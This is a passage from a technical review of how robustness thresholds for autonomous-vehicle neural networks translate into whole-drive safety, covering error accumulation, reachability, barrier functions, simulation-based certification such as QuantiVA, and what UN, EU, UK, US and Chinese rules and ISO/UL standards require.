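Another problem is that the rule refers to what the object network detects, not to what is on the road. If a disturbance makes the network miss the red light and it detects no car in front, p equals 1 whatever the vehicle does, so the system can drive through the red light and still fully satisfy its formal specification. Using the dataset's labels for the red light and the car in front would close this gap in testing, because the permitted actions would then depend on the true scene.

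## Does a threshold on single decisions make a whole drive safe?

A car that makes five decisions a second makes 20 of them in four seconds. If each is right with a probability of 0.95 and errors occur independently, the probability that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A decision system that just meets a 95 percent threshold would therefore make at least one mistake in almost two out of three such stretches. But this figure relies on errors being independent, and it counts every mistake as a failure.

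### Errors that last and errors that pass

Low sun or a dirty lens affects every picture for seconds or minutes, so a car that gets one decision wrong is likely to get the next one wrong too. The table compares three patterns of error over 20 decisions. In all three, each decision has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. In the clustered pattern, the decision after a wrong one is also wrong half the time. In the persistent pattern, a fault is present for either all 20 decisions or none of them.

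| Pattern | All 20 right | At least five wrong in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 0.0005% |
| Clustered | 57% | 2.6% |
| Persistent | 95% | 5% |

For a car with a persistent fault, assuming that mistakes are independent greatly overstates the risk if one mistake is enough to cause harm, but understates it by a factor of about 10,000 if harm takes a full second of mistakes.

The second case is usually closer to real driving, because a later decision can correct a brief mistake. In the simulated steering study, Ghalan and colleagues calculate how far a constant steering error moves the car sideways:

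y = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed, T is how long the error lasts, Δδ is the error in radians and L is the wheelbase. At their test speed of 8.94 metres per second, the tolerated error of 0.84 degrees takes 1.85 seconds to carry the car out of its lane. If it lasts for only one decision, or 0.2 seconds, the car moves 8 millimetres. It then points half a degree off course and drifts by about 8 centimetres a second until a later decision corrects it.

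Ghalan and colleagues therefore judge a network by its sustained steering error rather than its peak. The result then depends on the 1.85 seconds, which they fitted to driving on the simulated highway and reused unchanged on the city road. It also depends on speed. At 30 metres per second, the same formula would allow an error of only about 0.07 degrees.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when they apply to different road users instead of different moments in time. *CoSel* (2026), a method for end-to-end driving, calculates the probability that a planned path is safe by treating other road users as independent. For test paths in simulated towns, a predicted collision risk of 35 percent corresponded to an observed rate of 24 percent. Overestimating risk is the safer error, but some of the gap may come from the predictions for individual road users rather than from assuming independence.

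### A bound that needs no independence

The union bound holds for any pattern of errors:

P(at least one of n decisions is wrong) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that decision i is wrong. For 20 decisions at 5 percent each, the sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because every stretch of 20 decisions could contain exactly one mistake, at a random position.

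The bound becomes useful only with much higher thresholds. To guarantee a 95 percent probability that all 20 decisions are right, the threshold for each must be 99.75 percent. For one minute of driving, or 300 decisions, it must be 99.983 percent. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95 percent confidence that a single scene meets the 99.983 percent threshold requires about 18,000 trials, compared with 59 for a 95 percent threshold.

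Even without independence, 0.95²⁰ is still a guaranteed minimum for the probability that all 20 decisions are right, but only if each decision is at least 95 percent likely to be right after every possible history of correct decisions. The certificates in the earlier sections don't establish this, because testing a chosen scene with fresh noise reveals little about a car that has been driving in fog for the past ten seconds.

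Both calculations also need error probabilities for the situations the car encounters. Marzari and colleagues stress in their survey that a policy influences which situations arise, since each action changes the next state. If the car drifts slightly towards the kerb, its camera produces images that may be missing from a list of test scenes recorded in the middle of the lane.

### Step-wise and multi-step verification

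A step-wise check, such as the proofs described earlier, covers one decision and needs only the network. A multi-step check examines whether any run from a given set of starting states can ever reach an unsafe state. It also needs a model of how the car and its surroundings move. Marzari and colleagues list only three multi-step methods in their table of verification methods, and report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks.

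A car can leave its lane even if its policy is robust at every step. Suppose no permitted disturbance changes the steering angle by more than 0.5 degrees, well inside the tolerance of 0.84. A slightly misaligned camera could still shift every command by the full 0.5 degrees in the same direction. A policy that steers back by 1 degree per metre of offset from the lane centre cancels this shift at 0.5 metres, and the car stays in its lane. A policy that steers back by only 0.5 degrees per metre doesn't cancel it until 1 metre, by which point the car has left its lane. Both policies pass the step-wise test because it doesn't measure how strongly a policy corrects the car's position.

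### Reachability over time

Reachability analysis repeatedly applies the methods used to bound a single decision. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, combines the policy π and the motion model f into one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which maps each state to the next. Starting from a set of initial states, a verifier calculates a set that contains every state reachable in one step, then repeats the calculation from that set. The sequence of sets is called a reachable tube. If the tube contains no unsafe state, no run from the initial set can become unsafe within the period covered.

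Each set usually includes some states that the car can't reach, and the next step inherits them. Suppose a car starts up to 0.1 metres from the lane centre and each decision halves its offset:

next y = y − 0.5y.

After five decisions, the true offset is at most 3 millimetres. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two y's as unrelated, so the range grows by half at every step and reaches 0.76 metres. The proof fails after one second, although the car is almost exactly in the middle of its lane.

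Simplifying the formula solves the problem here, but a neural network can't be simplified this way. Marzari and colleagues describe a method that tracks linear relations and splits the starting set, but its bounds still get looser as the period gets longer. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods often had large errors of this kind, and that general reachability tools such as CORA and JuliaReach now include algorithms designed for neural networks.

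Other drivers add uncertainty that no algorithm can remove, so the model must assume limits on what they will do. If a driver can accelerate or brake by up to 3 metres per second squared, the possible positions span 3 metres after one second and 48 metres after four. Near junctions, *CoSel* found that requiring a path to avoid every predicted movement of other road users ruled out most paths on which the car kept moving. The method therefore accepts paths that conflict only with unlikely movements, and checks again at the next decision.

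These difficulties help explain why the review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence for such systems is mostly benchmark results and that formal verification is much less developed.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, state the condition that makes it useful. For every safe state x and every disturbance d,

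h(f(x, d)) ≥ γ · h(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

Here f includes the policy. If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, so a condition on single steps guarantees safety indefinitely.

For a car that approaches a stationary vehicle and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, a suitable function is the gap minus the braking distance, h = gap − v²/12. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres, h is 6.7. Holding speed for one more decision reduces h to 2.7, which is acceptable with γ = 0.3. Holding speed again would reduce h to −1.3, so the car has to brake at the second decision. Full braking shortens the gap and the braking distance by the same amount, which keeps h at 2.7 until the car stops.

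A robustness requirement could use this function to identify the decisions that matter. When only braking satisfies the condition, the system must choose to brake under every disturbance. If it does so under only 95 percent of them, the guarantee no longer holds for unlimited time, and risk again accumulates with each step.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues accept such a weaker guarantee because they assume the motion model is unknown. From sampled transitions, they establish with confidence 1−δ that at least a share 1−α₁ of the safe states lead to another safe state with probability at least 1−α₂. They say this doesn't make every run safe, and they suggest reapplying the method at each step. The guarantee can leave out a share of the safe states, up to α₁, which is a weakness because these could all lie near the edge of the lane, where a drifting car ends up. The method also assumes that disturbances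 are independent between steps, so it doesn't cover a lasting sensor fault.

For complicated systems, developers often train a second network to serve as the barrier function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that a learned function guarantees nothing until someone verifies it, either by sampling runs or by reachability analysis. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, learn their barrier function from sampled runs. They assume that every starting state is safe and that training runs represent runs in use. They tested it on standard reinforcement learning tasks, not road vehicles.

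In traffic, the disturbance d has to include everything other drivers might do. If a driver brakes harder than the barrier function allows for, the proof no longer applies.

### Checking whole runs by sampling

Statistical model checking treats the whole run as a single trial, as GS and colleagues did with their simulated robots, so testers don't have to extrapolate from one decision to many. A tester simulates complete drives, counts how many satisfy a formal specification and applies the same sampling formulas as for single decisions. The result automatically accounts for persistent faults, corrections and drift if the simulator includes them at realistic frequencies. The simulated traffic must also behave like real traffic.

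Simulating long runs takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, simulated a straight road, a junction, a roundabout and a curve separately and combined the results. They tested a neural driving policy supplied with the MetaDrive simulator. Multiplying the success rates would ignore how the car leaves one section and enters the next, so they gave more weight to runs whose starting state resembled the end of the previous section and kept track of any partial progress towards a violation.

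Full simulations of a straight road followed by a junction gave a success rate of 67.5 percent for the rule that the car must not crawl for more than three consecutive steps, while the combined estimate was 70.7 percent. The largest error was for sustained steering, where the estimate was 42.6 percent instead of 31.0. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this error to the link between sections, because the separate simulations started from states that didn't match well enough. For the two safety rules, the combined estimate was too favourable in nine of 14 cases, by up to 7.8 percentage points. The method also assumes that the policy uses only the current state, not memory of earlier ones. None of the rules concerned collisions, and the policy wasn't trained to follow them, so the low success rates don't indicate how safe the policy is.

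Proma and Vázquez (2025) take a related approach with an industrial vehicle in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*. They measure how often one situation leads to another and use a program to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe situation. Such a model can represent errors that occur in clusters, which a single percentage per decision can't.

Large datasets often come from a small number of independent runs. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that warns if following the planned path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. Its 40,455 frames come from 90 simulated episodes of 30 scenarios. With two models, the monitor's output included "unsafe" for 89.6 and 88.4 percent of the paths that led to a collision. These results were close enough to the required rate to pass a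 statistical check, but more than one in ten dangerous paths received no warning.

### QuantiVA: certifying a complete driving system in a simulator

*QUANTIVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) certified whole runs of Interfuser, a driving system that ranked first on the public leaderboard of the CARLA simulator, treating the system as a black box. Each run depends on a list of settings θ, including the speed of another road user, the distance at which that road user acts and eight weather values. The safety margin ρ(θ) is the smallest distance between the car and any other road user during the run, and it must be at least 0.2 metres.

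One run takes over two minutes, so nobody can try every setting. Li and colleagues train a small neural network f, called a surrogate, to predict the margin from the settings. They then draw K new settings at random, run the simulator and record the largest difference λ between prediction and result. If a verifier proves that

f(θ) − λ ≥ 0.2 for every θ in the range,

the driving system is safe wherever the surrogate's error is at most λ. The sample size determines how often the error may be larger:

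ε ≥ (2/K) · (ln(1/η) + 1).

Here ε is the tolerated share of settings and η is the permitted error rate of the test. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, K must be at least 1,582. The result is a guarantee of the form "with 99.9 percent confidence, the car avoids a collision in at least 99 percent of cases". This minimum for K is stricter than necessary. Since λ is the largest of K random values, the zero-failure formula applies and 688 runs would be enough.

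If the proof fails, the program adds training data and tries again, up to six times. It then splits the range at the most influential setting and repeats the process on each half. Repeated attempts lower the confidence, which after six attempts on one region is closer to 99.4 than 99.9 percent.

When the proof fails but no sampled run has violated the margin, Li and colleagues award a second grade of certificate based on the samples alone. They consider this grade much weaker, but both grades limit the share of unsafe settings to 1 percent. The proof adds a lower bound on the margin for each setting.

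They tested five traffic scenarios, four of them at two locations each.

| Scenario | Other road user's speed | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 2 to 2.5 m/s | No failures, proof for part of the range | Proof for the whole range |
| Pedestrian walks ahead | 1 to 2 m/s | No failures, proof for part of the range | Proof for the whole range |
| Car cuts in ahead of a van | 4 to 5 m/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |
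| Pedestrian crosses | 2 to 3 m/s, then 1 to 2 m/s | Unsafe | No failures, no proof |
| Car runs a red light | 5.5 to 6.5 m/s | Unsafe | Not tested |

Five of the nine cases received some certificate, and the other four had counterexamples. In the first braking case, λ was 8.21 metres over the whole range, so a proof would have required the surrogate to predict a margin of more than 8.4 metres everywhere. Splitting the range reduced λ to 1.32 metres in the half with the sun higher in the sky, which allowed the proof to succeed there.

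At the first pedestrian crossing, 591 of 2,933 sampled runs were unsafe in the less foggy half of the range, compared with 144 of 2,933 in the foggier half. Li and colleagues suspect that Interfuser drives more cautiously in fog. The program chose some of the sampled settings because they looked dangerous, so these counts aren't reliable estimates of the failure rate.

As a check, the team ran a genetic algorithm for up to 14 days per case, searching for collisions by varying the most dangerous settings found so far. It found none in three of the four cases with braking cars or pedestrians walking ahead. In the fourth, it found six unsafe runs out of 3,150, the worst with a margin of 1.9 centimetres. All six were outside the region covered by the proof. The certificate for the rest of the range allows a 1 percent failure rate, so these runs don't contradict it, but they show that a certified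 scenario can contain collisions or near misses that a search can find.

An unusually large λ also led Li and colleagues to discover strange behaviour that collision tests had missed. Interfuser stopped in the middle of the road for distant red lights, and at the second pedestrian crossing it braked for a red light that didn't exist. Unnecessary stops make it easier to keep a distance from a pedestrian, so they may have helped that case pass.

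### What the QuantiVA guarantee leaves out

The certificate covers only the tested scenarios and ranges. In the braking scenario, the car ahead travels at 7 to 9 kilometres an hour, so the result does not apply to emergency braking on a motorway. Li and colleagues also built a busier scene with pedestrians, a motorcycle and a vehicle changing lanes, for which they report 43 problem cases but no certificate.

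The 99 percent refers to settings drawn evenly from the permitted ranges, but real weather and traffic aren't distributed evenly. If the unsafe 1 percent of settings describes conditions that a city has on one day in ten, the failure rate in that scenario could be ten times as high. Li and colleagues also assume that the settings completely determine how the simulator and the other road users behave, whereas a real pedestrian may hesitate in one run and not in the next.

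Risk accumulates across certified scenarios just as it does across single decisions. If a trip contains 20 such encounters and each independently has exactly a 99 percent chance of ending safely, the chance that all of them end safely is only 82 percent. Converting these figures to accident rates per hour requires data on how often each encounter occurs.

Finally, all the runs took place in a simulator. Li and colleagues state that their method can't be applied directly to real roads, because a list of settings can't fully describe a real environment and nobody can sample real conditions evenly. Simulated sensors and drivers also differ from real ones in ways that more simulated runs can't reveal. Curcio and colleagues had already shown, with cart and drone controllers, that a certified policy can fail on a real machine or in a more realistic simulator.

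Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to measure part of this gap. They first estimate ranges for how often a vision system makes each kind of error, and calculate the lowest probability of safe behaviour across those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the error rates there are to fall within the same ranges.

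Suppose a proof allows for a lane-detection error in 2 to 4 percent of frames. If 500 independent frames from a new town contain 15 errors, the probability that the true error rate there lies in this range is about 80 percent, assuming every rate was equally likely beforehand. With 30 errors, that probability falls to about 1 percent, and the proof is practically useless in that town. The method assumes that the controller and the vehicle's motion are known exactly, and Peper and colleagues have tested it only on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car that must gain enough momentum to climb a hill.

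## Where should the number come from, and what do regulators require?

Regulators mostly judge an automated vehicle by how often it causes harm, by comparison with human drivers, or by the manufacturer's safety evidence. These tests apply to the whole vehicle, whereas a 95 percent threshold usually applies to single decisions. To justify such a threshold, a developer has to derive it from an accident target or from the consequences of right and wrong decisions.

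### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, describes two votes on identical texts. Countries in a 1958 agreement accepted the rules unanimously, and manufacturers in any of these countries will be able to sell their vehicles in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the rules to a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. The version under the 1958 agreement is number 185 (UNECE, 2026).

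As of October 2026, Regulation 185 is probably not yet in force. The secretary of the working group behind the text told AFP he expected it to enter into force in January 2027. The Emirati news agency WAM, in *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), instead reported a wait of roughly one month. January is more plausible because regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take effect at least six months after adoption.

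The central principle of the draft global regulation is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Manufacturers have to show this in a safety case, which is a documented set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). An approval authority or a designated assessor then reviews the safety case.

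The draft rules have no single "bright-line" performance metric, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Under a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful human driver would achieve, and no approach would be presumed better than another.

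A manufacturer could therefore use a robustness percentage as evidence in its safety case. It would still have to argue that a vehicle with this percentage drives as well as a careful human, because a figure of 95% does not show this by itself.

### The EU's figure of one death in ten million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the clearest numerical target. It covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for use in a predefined area, on a fixed route or for automated parking. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an "indicative" criterion for bringing such systems to market. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads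 to no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules, mainly to prepare for the approval of self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. It did not change the annex containing the 10⁻⁷ figure, and that annex sets no minimum robustness percentage.

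According to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the figure comes from aggregated data on current road accidents in the EU. It therefore reflects average driving, including by drunk and distracted people, rather than the "competently and carefully driven" vehicles that the regulation also mentions. The JRC lists injury rates, collision rates and the energy of impacts as possible alternatives. It also suggests that manufacturers consider the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles and tighten their criteria over time.

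No manufacturer can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on the road before launch. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure test, demonstrating it with 95 percent confidence requires about 30 million hours without a death. AFP cites a figure of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States combined in 2025. If all of them ran the same unchanged software around the clock, they would need about five months to accumulate those hours.

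The EU regulation does set pass/fail requirements for particular scenarios. For example, the vehicle must avoid hitting a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 kilometres an hour, at any vehicle speed up to 60. If another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a minimum. The published minimum values follow the formula

t = v/(2b) + r + w/2,

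where v is the closing speed, b is the strongest braking, r is the delay before braking and w is the time it takes to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour, with b = 6 metres per second squared, r = 0.1 seconds and w = 0.3 seconds, the minimum is 1.64 seconds. The road user must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

The vehicle has to meet the cut-in requirement in all environmental conditions, so it may not fail under even 5 percent of disturbances. A manufacturer may deviate from the listed parameters if it documents its own assumptions and shows that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk, but a certificate for 95 percent of fog and glare conditions would not by itself show that the vehicle complies.

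Manufacturers' submissions for approval include entries for the acceptance criteria and the "uncertainty of the results". A developer could state the threshold τ in the first and the confidence level 1−δ in the second, although the regulation doesn't require either value.

### Britain, the United States and China

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety to improve as a result of their use. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to drive itself to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The second condition limits a probability, but the Act does not state the limit.

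In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and several states run permit schemes. In January 2026, NHTSA invited comments on the draft UN rules in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of such rules, but can decline in writing. The American vote in June therefore didn't by itself create a legal duty for manufacturers.

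China is preparing mandatory national standards based on the UN rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They will contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't rely on one within their permitted conditions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), from the state news site China.org.cn, reports that the standard has been drafted, is going through approval and introduces standardised test scenarios. It may therefore rely more on fixed tests than the UN text does. Neither announcement mentions a robustness percentage.

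### What the technical standards require

Standards bodies address robustness more directly than lawmakers, but they also leave the number to the developer.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any defect, such as when low sun blinds a camera that works as designed or when fog changes a braking decision. The standard describes how to find the conditions that trigger such hazards, set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derive validation targets from that criterion. The developer has to supply the criterion, and comparison with human drivers is one recognised way to set it.

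ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the whole life of an AI component in a road vehicle, including its safety requirements, training data and the final argument that it is safe enough. Robustness is one of the properties a developer has to consider, but the required level depends on the component's role in the vehicle.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case must address and requires indicators that show whether the case's assumptions still hold in service. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance. A company could use the share of changed decisions as one of its indicators and would have to justify the limit it chose.

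ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to the subject because it covers formal methods for assessing neural network robustness. It describes properties to check, such as whether a network's output stays stable throughout a set of inputs. A user can apply it to prove local robustness, but has to choose the disturbance set and how many scenes must pass.

| Rule or standard | Accident rate | Comparison with human drivers | Process or evidence | Robustness percentage |
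|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of 2026 | None fixed | Yes | Safety case, monitoring | None fixed |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Indicative, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Yes | Safety concept, audits, scenario tests | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | None | Yes | Authorisation, safety principles | None |
| US federal rules | None | None | Self-certification, crash reports | None |
| Planned Chinese standard | None announced | In the UN rules it builds on | Test scenarios, user training | None announced |
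| ISO 21448 | Developer sets a criterion | Optional | Yes | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | None | Yes | Developer decides |
| UL 4600 | None | None | Safety case, indicators | Developer decides |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | None | None | Methods for formal assessment | User decides |

As far as is known, none of these texts requires driving decisions to be at least 95 percent robust. A manufacturer that advertises a "95 percent robust" system is therefore using its own criterion, not a legal one.

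### Deriving a threshold from an accident target

The JRC describes a way to divide an accident target into smaller targets that engineers can test separately. It applies when a failure requires several things to go wrong together and these are at least partly independent. For a decision system, the calculation could be

h = N · q · (1 − τ) · d · f.

Here h is the number of deaths per hour, N is the number of decisions per hour, and q is the chance that a disturbance of the tested kind is present. 1 − τ is the largest share of such disturbances that may change the action, and d is the share of those changed actions that are dangerous. Finally, f is the chance that the fallback fails to correct a dangerous action and someone dies.

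At ten decisions a second, N is 36,000. If disturbances are always present and τ is 95 percent, up to 1,800 decisions an hour may change, which is one every two seconds on average, or three minutes of changed driving in every hour.

Most of these changes would do no harm, which is why the other factors matter. Solving for the threshold gives

τ = 1 − h/(N · q · d · f).

Suppose, for illustration, that disturbances affect 1 percent of decisions, one changed action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the fallback fails fatally in one dangerous case in 1,000. The car makes 360 disturbed decisions an hour, and each changed one has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death. A target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour then allows 0.1 changed decisions an hour, which is 0.028 percent of the 360 disturbed decisions, so τ must be about 99.97 percent.

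A 95 percent threshold would allow 18 changed decisions an hour and 180 times the target number of deaths. It would be enough only if the fallback failed fatally in at most one of every 180,000 dangerous cases.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column gives the number of failure-free trials needed to establish the threshold for one scene with 95 percent confidence.

| Disturbance present | Changed action dangerous | Fallback fails fatally | Required threshold | Trials per scene |
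|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of decisions | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 99.9997% | about 1.1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.997% | about 108,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.97% | about 10,800 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 97.2% | 107 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 72.2% | 10 |

The thresholds range from 72 percent to almost 100 percent, though no row is obviously unreasonable. A manufacturer could justify nearly any τ with optimistic estimates of the other factors. An approval authority should therefore require evidence for d and f that is at least as strong as the evidence for the robustness percentage.

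These estimates also have to apply to the same situations. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses overall might fail once in 20 in dense fog, because the fog that changed the decision also hides the obstacle from the backup sensor. This would raise the 99.97 percent threshold in the example to 99.9994 percent. The formula remains valid if each factor is a probability given all the earlier ones, but multiplying averages from separate tests can make the vehicle look much safer than it is.

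The target must also cover other causes of death, such as brake defects and mistakes in undisturbed scenes. If the developer reserves a tenth of the permitted deaths for disturbed decisions, the tolerated share of changed decisions also falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the robustness threshold rises from 99.97 to 99.997 percent.

Disturbances outside the tested set can be enough to exceed the limit on changed decisions. Suppose one decision in 10,000 meets a disturbance outside the set, and half of these decisions change. That adds 1.8 changed decisions an hour, 18 times the total the example allows. Even a worst-case proof for the tested set, with τ = 100 percent, wouldn't prevent these 1.8 changes.

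The formula is too strict in assuming that every disturbed decision only just meets the threshold, since most decisions on an open road are probably far more robust. It also appears too strict for a car that decides more often. At 20 decisions a second, the tolerated share halves, although each decision is in effect for only half as long and should be less likely to do harm. A developer who changes N therefore has to estimate d again. The developer also has to do so if errors come in long runs, which leave the expected number of changed decisions the same but make each one more dangerous.

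The developer can instead use human drivers as the benchmark by replacing 10⁻⁷ with those drivers' death rate on the same kind of roads. If careful drivers cause deaths at half the hourly rate suggested in the footnote, the tolerated share of changed decisions also halves, and τ in the main example rises from 99.972 to 99.986 percent. However, the JRC warns that accident data are difficult to break down to match a vehicle's operational design domain, and that data on the most severe crashes are limited.

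### Deriving a threshold from costs

An accident target limits total harm but doesn't determine which actions a vehicle should refuse. For that, a developer can compare the cost of acting with the cost of the fallback. Suppose an action has a probability p of being right. If it is wrong, it costs C_wrong on average, while the fallback costs C_fallback more than the right action would. Acting is the cheaper choice if

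(1 − p) · C_wrong ≤ C_fallback,

which gives the threshold

τ = 1 − C_fallback/C_wrong.

A threshold of 95 percent is therefore right only if a wrong action is 20 times as bad as the fallback. A developer who uses this threshold for every action implicitly assumes that the ratio is the same for all of them.

| Decision (illustrative costs) | Wrong action | Fallback | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
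| Speed up slightly on an empty road | €5 | €1 | 80% |
| Leave a parking space at walking pace | €20 | €1 | 95% |
| Change lane, with an empty lane behind the car | €1,000 | €1 | 99.9% |
| Change lane, with a lorry close behind the car | €1,000 | €50 | 95% |
| Drive on past a pedestrian at the kerb | €100,000 | €1 | 99.999% |

The costs are averages over all wrong actions of that kind. A wrong lane change costs €1,000 on average if, for example, one in 1,000 leads to a crash that costs a million euros and the rest have no consequences. The two lane changes have the same cost of error but different thresholds because braking is more dangerous with a lorry behind. If the fallback costs as much as a wrong action, the threshold drops to zero and the car should always act.

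The robustness percentage can stand in for p only if it measures how often the action is safe, rather than how often it stays the same. Even then, it covers only disturbed inputs, and the car may not be able to detect whether its current input is disturbed. If only 1 percent of inputs are disturbed and the car always acts safely on the rest, an action that is 90 percent robust is safe 99.9 percent of the time, which is enough for the first lane change in the table. But once the car detects fog, it should use the probability that the action is safe in fog, and 90 percent is far too low.

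A poor fallback has opposite effects on the threshold in the two derivations. In the accident formula, a fallback that fails more often raises the threshold, because it corrects fewer dangerous actions. In the cost formula, a higher fallback cost lowers the threshold, because refusing an action becomes less attractive. Both results are correct, because the accident formula describes a safety layer that acts after a wrong decision, whereas the cost formula describes a gate that uses the fallback in place of the decision.

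This means a vehicle can follow the cost rule and still be too dangerous. When every option is bad, the rule selects the least bad one, much like the relative probabilistic shield. It would also give manufacturers an incentive to build a poor fallback, since more actions would then pass. A sensible requirement therefore uses the accident target to decide where the vehicle may drive, and the cost rule to decide which actions it should refuse there.

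Setting the costs is partly an ethical decision, because an unnecessary stop mainly affects passengers, while a wrong decision to drive on may injure a pedestrian. The European Commission's regulation forbids manufacturers from giving the protection of people inside the vehicle priority over that of people outside, and from weighing lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore couldn't lower its threshold by giving a pedestrian's injury less weight than a passenger's. However, the regulation doesn't specify how many minutes of delay equal one injury, a figure the cost formula requires.

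### Where 95 percent comes from

The number comes from statistics, not vehicle safety. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), Ronald Fisher proposed treating a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than one time in 20. For a normal distribution, this limit is about two standard errors from the mean, and Fisher called it convenient. 95 percent also became the usual level for the confidence intervals that Jerzy Neyman developed in the 1930s.

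Both conventions describe how often a statistical procedure errs, which is the role of δ in a robustness requirement, so they aren't a reason to choose τ = 0.95. Fisher worked at an agricultural research station, where scientists could repeat an experiment after a misleading result. A car that makes ten decisions a second has much less opportunity to recover if one in 20 is wrong. Fisher later objected to using one fixed level for every question and thought researchers should consider the evidence and circumstances of each case.

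Engineers sometimes apply the 95 percent figure to the system's performance as well as to confidence in the test. In nuclear safety analysis, a common criterion requires 95 percent confidence that a calculated quantity, such as a fuel temperature, has at least a 95 percent probability of staying within its limit. Analysts often run 59 simulations to establish this, the same number as in the zero-failure test. But the criterion applies to an accident that is already supposed to be very rare, and the limit usually includes a further margin. Ordinary sensor noise is not rare, and a driving decision made under it has no such margin.

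Researchers also choose failure limits partly by habit. GS and colleagues used a 5 percent limit for their simulated robots, while Curcio and colleagues used 1 percent for their controllers. The smaller limit allows a stronger claim, but neither figure comes from road accident rates.

### One threshold for all actions, or several?

A uniform threshold has practical advantages. An inspector can compare every lower bound with the same number, and a buyer can compare two vehicles without studying how each manufacturer values a delay or an injury. It also removes the need to sort actions into classes, which is difficult because a routine lane change may become an emergency swerve half a second later. If there were several thresholds, a manufacturer would have an incentive to put such cases in the lenient class.

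A uniform threshold can't suit every action. With the illustrative costs above, a threshold of 95 percent would reject a slight acceleration that is 90 percent robust, even though accepting it costs less than the fallback. It would also let the car drive past a pedestrian with a 5 percent chance of error, at an expected cost of €5,000, to avoid a stop that costs €1. Raising the threshold to 99.999 percent would protect the pedestrian but make the car reject many harmless actions, and each rejection carries its own risk.

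Under a uniform threshold, a developer can also manipulate the result by changing the mix of disturbances in the test set. Suppose a braking decision withstands 99.9 percent of mild disturbances but only 60 percent of severe ones. If the test set is half mild and half severe, the decision scores about 80 percent and fails. If the developer changes the mix to 90 percent mild, the decision scores 95.9 percent and passes, with no change to the vehicle or the threshold.

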